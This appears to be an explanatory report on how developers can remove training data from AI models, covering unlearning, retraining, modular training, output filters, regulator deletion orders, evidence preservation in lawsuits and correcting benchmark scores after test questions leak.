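A trained model can still run after its training files are deleted. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy pirated files but not any models. During training, each passage slightly changes the model's weights, and every later adjustment starts from those changed weights, so engineers can't simply subtract one source's contribution.

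Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define true unlearning by comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the data. If U is the altered model and R the retrained one, the method succeeds when

distance(U, R) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance and the distance compares the range of results that each procedure tends to produce.

By this standard, a model can forget too much. If other manuals cover the same pumps, a model retrained without the deleted manual might still answer 40% of the questions about it, so a model that refuses all of them has learned to refuse. A model can also keep a skill after forgetting the examples that taught it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised mathematical reasoning that can no longer answer the questions in that data but still solves similar problems because of the training.

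### Retraining and separable training

Retraining without the data is the most reliable and most expensive remedy. If a training run cost $100m and first used the source 90% of the way through, engineers can restart from a copy of the model saved just before that point and repeat the last 10% for about $10m, plus the cost of post-training. They can do this only if the register records when the run first used the source.

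Developers replace their models often, so they can also remove data by leaving it out of the next model and retiring the old one. The music generator Suno took this approach after settling Warner Music's copyright suit in November 2025. It trained its v6 models from scratch on different data and planned to retire the older models when v6 launched in September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026).

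Suno's v6 may not be a complete break from the earlier models. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that v6 used technical and preference "learnings" from them. Suno learns from which of two generated songs a user prefers, so songs made by the old models may have influenced v6. Universal and Sony are also still suing over the old models, because retiring a model doesn't undo past copying.

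A developer can reduce the retraining needed to remove data by training a model in separable parts. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into groups, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal groups, removing a source confined to one group requires retraining only one of the 20 models, but each model learns from only 5% of the data.

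The Allen Institute for AI's FlexOlmo, published in 2025, reduces this drawback by attaching separately trained modules to a shared model. The modules improved results by an average of 41% over a model trained on public data alone, and the developer can detach any of them. This suits a large archive licensed for a fixed term. However, detaching a module does not fully remove its data's influence if engineers have used its output to train the others.

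### Unlearning and output filters

Unlearning methods alter a finished model, often by training it to make the unwanted text less likely. This takes far less compute than retraining, but the model often starts producing the text again.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested six unlearning methods. One of them reduced a model's accuracy on the text it was meant to forget from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of fine-tuning on the same text raised it to about 77%. That alone is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, since the fine-tuning could have taught it again. But fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored some of the accuracy, though more slowly. The paper also found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed permanent.

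Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that rounding to 4 bits restored more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings, and offers a method that substantially reduces the problem. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) compared seven unlearning methods and found that none combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit rounding, although rounding to 8 bits did no harm.

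Xu and colleagues, and Khan and Sohel, both used models with 6 to 8 billion weights, so their figures may not hold for frontier models. A developer that relies on unlearning should at least test the compressed version it will deploy, and test again after some fine-tuning. For personal data, it may be able to use PANAME, an open-source program that tests whether someone can extract such data from a model. French authorities were looking for testers in February 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026).

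Output filters are the quickest remedy. They block answers that contain, for example, a person's phone number or a long passage from a book, but they leave the weights unchanged. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) found that three leading companies' models still held long passages of copyrighted books despite such safeguards. If a model's weights are public, anyone can also run it without the filter. A filter makes sense as an immediate measure, or as a lasting one if the complaint is only about what the model writes.

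### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica over Facebook users' data. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo app Everalbum 90 days to delete models developed "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained user data, according to Mintz (2024). That wording could cover a model even if the improperly obtained data was a tiny fraction of its training set.

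The FTC may now use the remedy less. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

Two recent cases are especially relevant to buyers, because the company that received the data lost its models:

- **Clarifai.** The dating site OkCupid gave this facial-recognition company users' photos in 2014, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Clarifai then deleted three million photos and the models trained on them, although nobody had accused it of wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).
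- **Alipay.** South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored whether customers could cover their payments. Kakao Pay had supplied the data without users' consent and had to pay about $4.2m, according to PIPC (2025), the regulator's own statement. A Seoul court upheld the sanctions on Kakao Pay in June 2026, as Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, reports.

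Deletion orders from European regulators have to be proportionate. Fox Rothschild (2024) notes that regulators may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. A developer that can identify exactly which models used the data has a better chance of a narrow order.

### When the company has to keep the data

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. This duty can conflict with a promise to delete data.

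In May 2025 a court in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company put them in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could open, and used them for nothing else. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep older ones, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

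A buyer can remove disputed training data from every training system and keep one locked copy for its lawyers. EU law allows a company to refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but only to the extent that it needs the data for them.

Deleting data before a lawsuit can also cause legal trouble. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on two datasets of pirated books and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. It told the authors suing it that it had deleted them because it no longer used them, then withdrew that explanation and argued that its lawyers' advice about the deletion was confidential. A magistrate judge ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost the right to keep that advice confidential. Stein (2026) reversed the ruling in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. OpenAI has recovered versions of the datasets, which the authors say are incomplete.

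ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again* (2025) points out that Judge Alsup had criticised Anthropic for keeping its pirated books permanently. A developer can reduce the risks of both deleting and keeping data by following a written deletion schedule, asking counsel before each deletion and recording the reason at the time.

Opposing lawyers may ask for the register too. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 news publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that it had deleted chat logs and hidden for two years that it could search its training data for their articles. Whether or not that is true, a company with a good register can't credibly tell a court that such a search is impossible.

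### Correcting benchmark scores

A developer should correct a published benchmark score as soon as it confirms that the model trained on some of the benchmark's questions, rather than wait for a new model.

Suppose a model answered 312 of 500 questions correctly, or 62.4%, and a better search later shows that 30 of the questions had leaked. The model got 28 of those right, so its score on the other 470 is 284 ÷ 470, or 60.4%. The developer should publish the new score, the number of questions removed and the reason. Comparisons with other models should use the same 470 questions, since the leaked ones may have been unusually easy.

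The two-point change is within the test's margin of error, but the score is still worth correcting because a leak nearly always raises it. The correction matters most if it changes a ranking or a release decision. Leaked safety test questions are especially urgent because the model may look safer than it is.

Removing the leaked questions isn't always enough. In Chai and colleagues' experiment, training on some TruthfulQA questions greatly raised scores on the rest. The developer should withdraw a score if the leaked questions seem likely to have raised results on the others, if most of the test leaked, or if it can't tell which questions did. It should then retest the model with new questions and use the register to find every other model whose score needs the same treatment.
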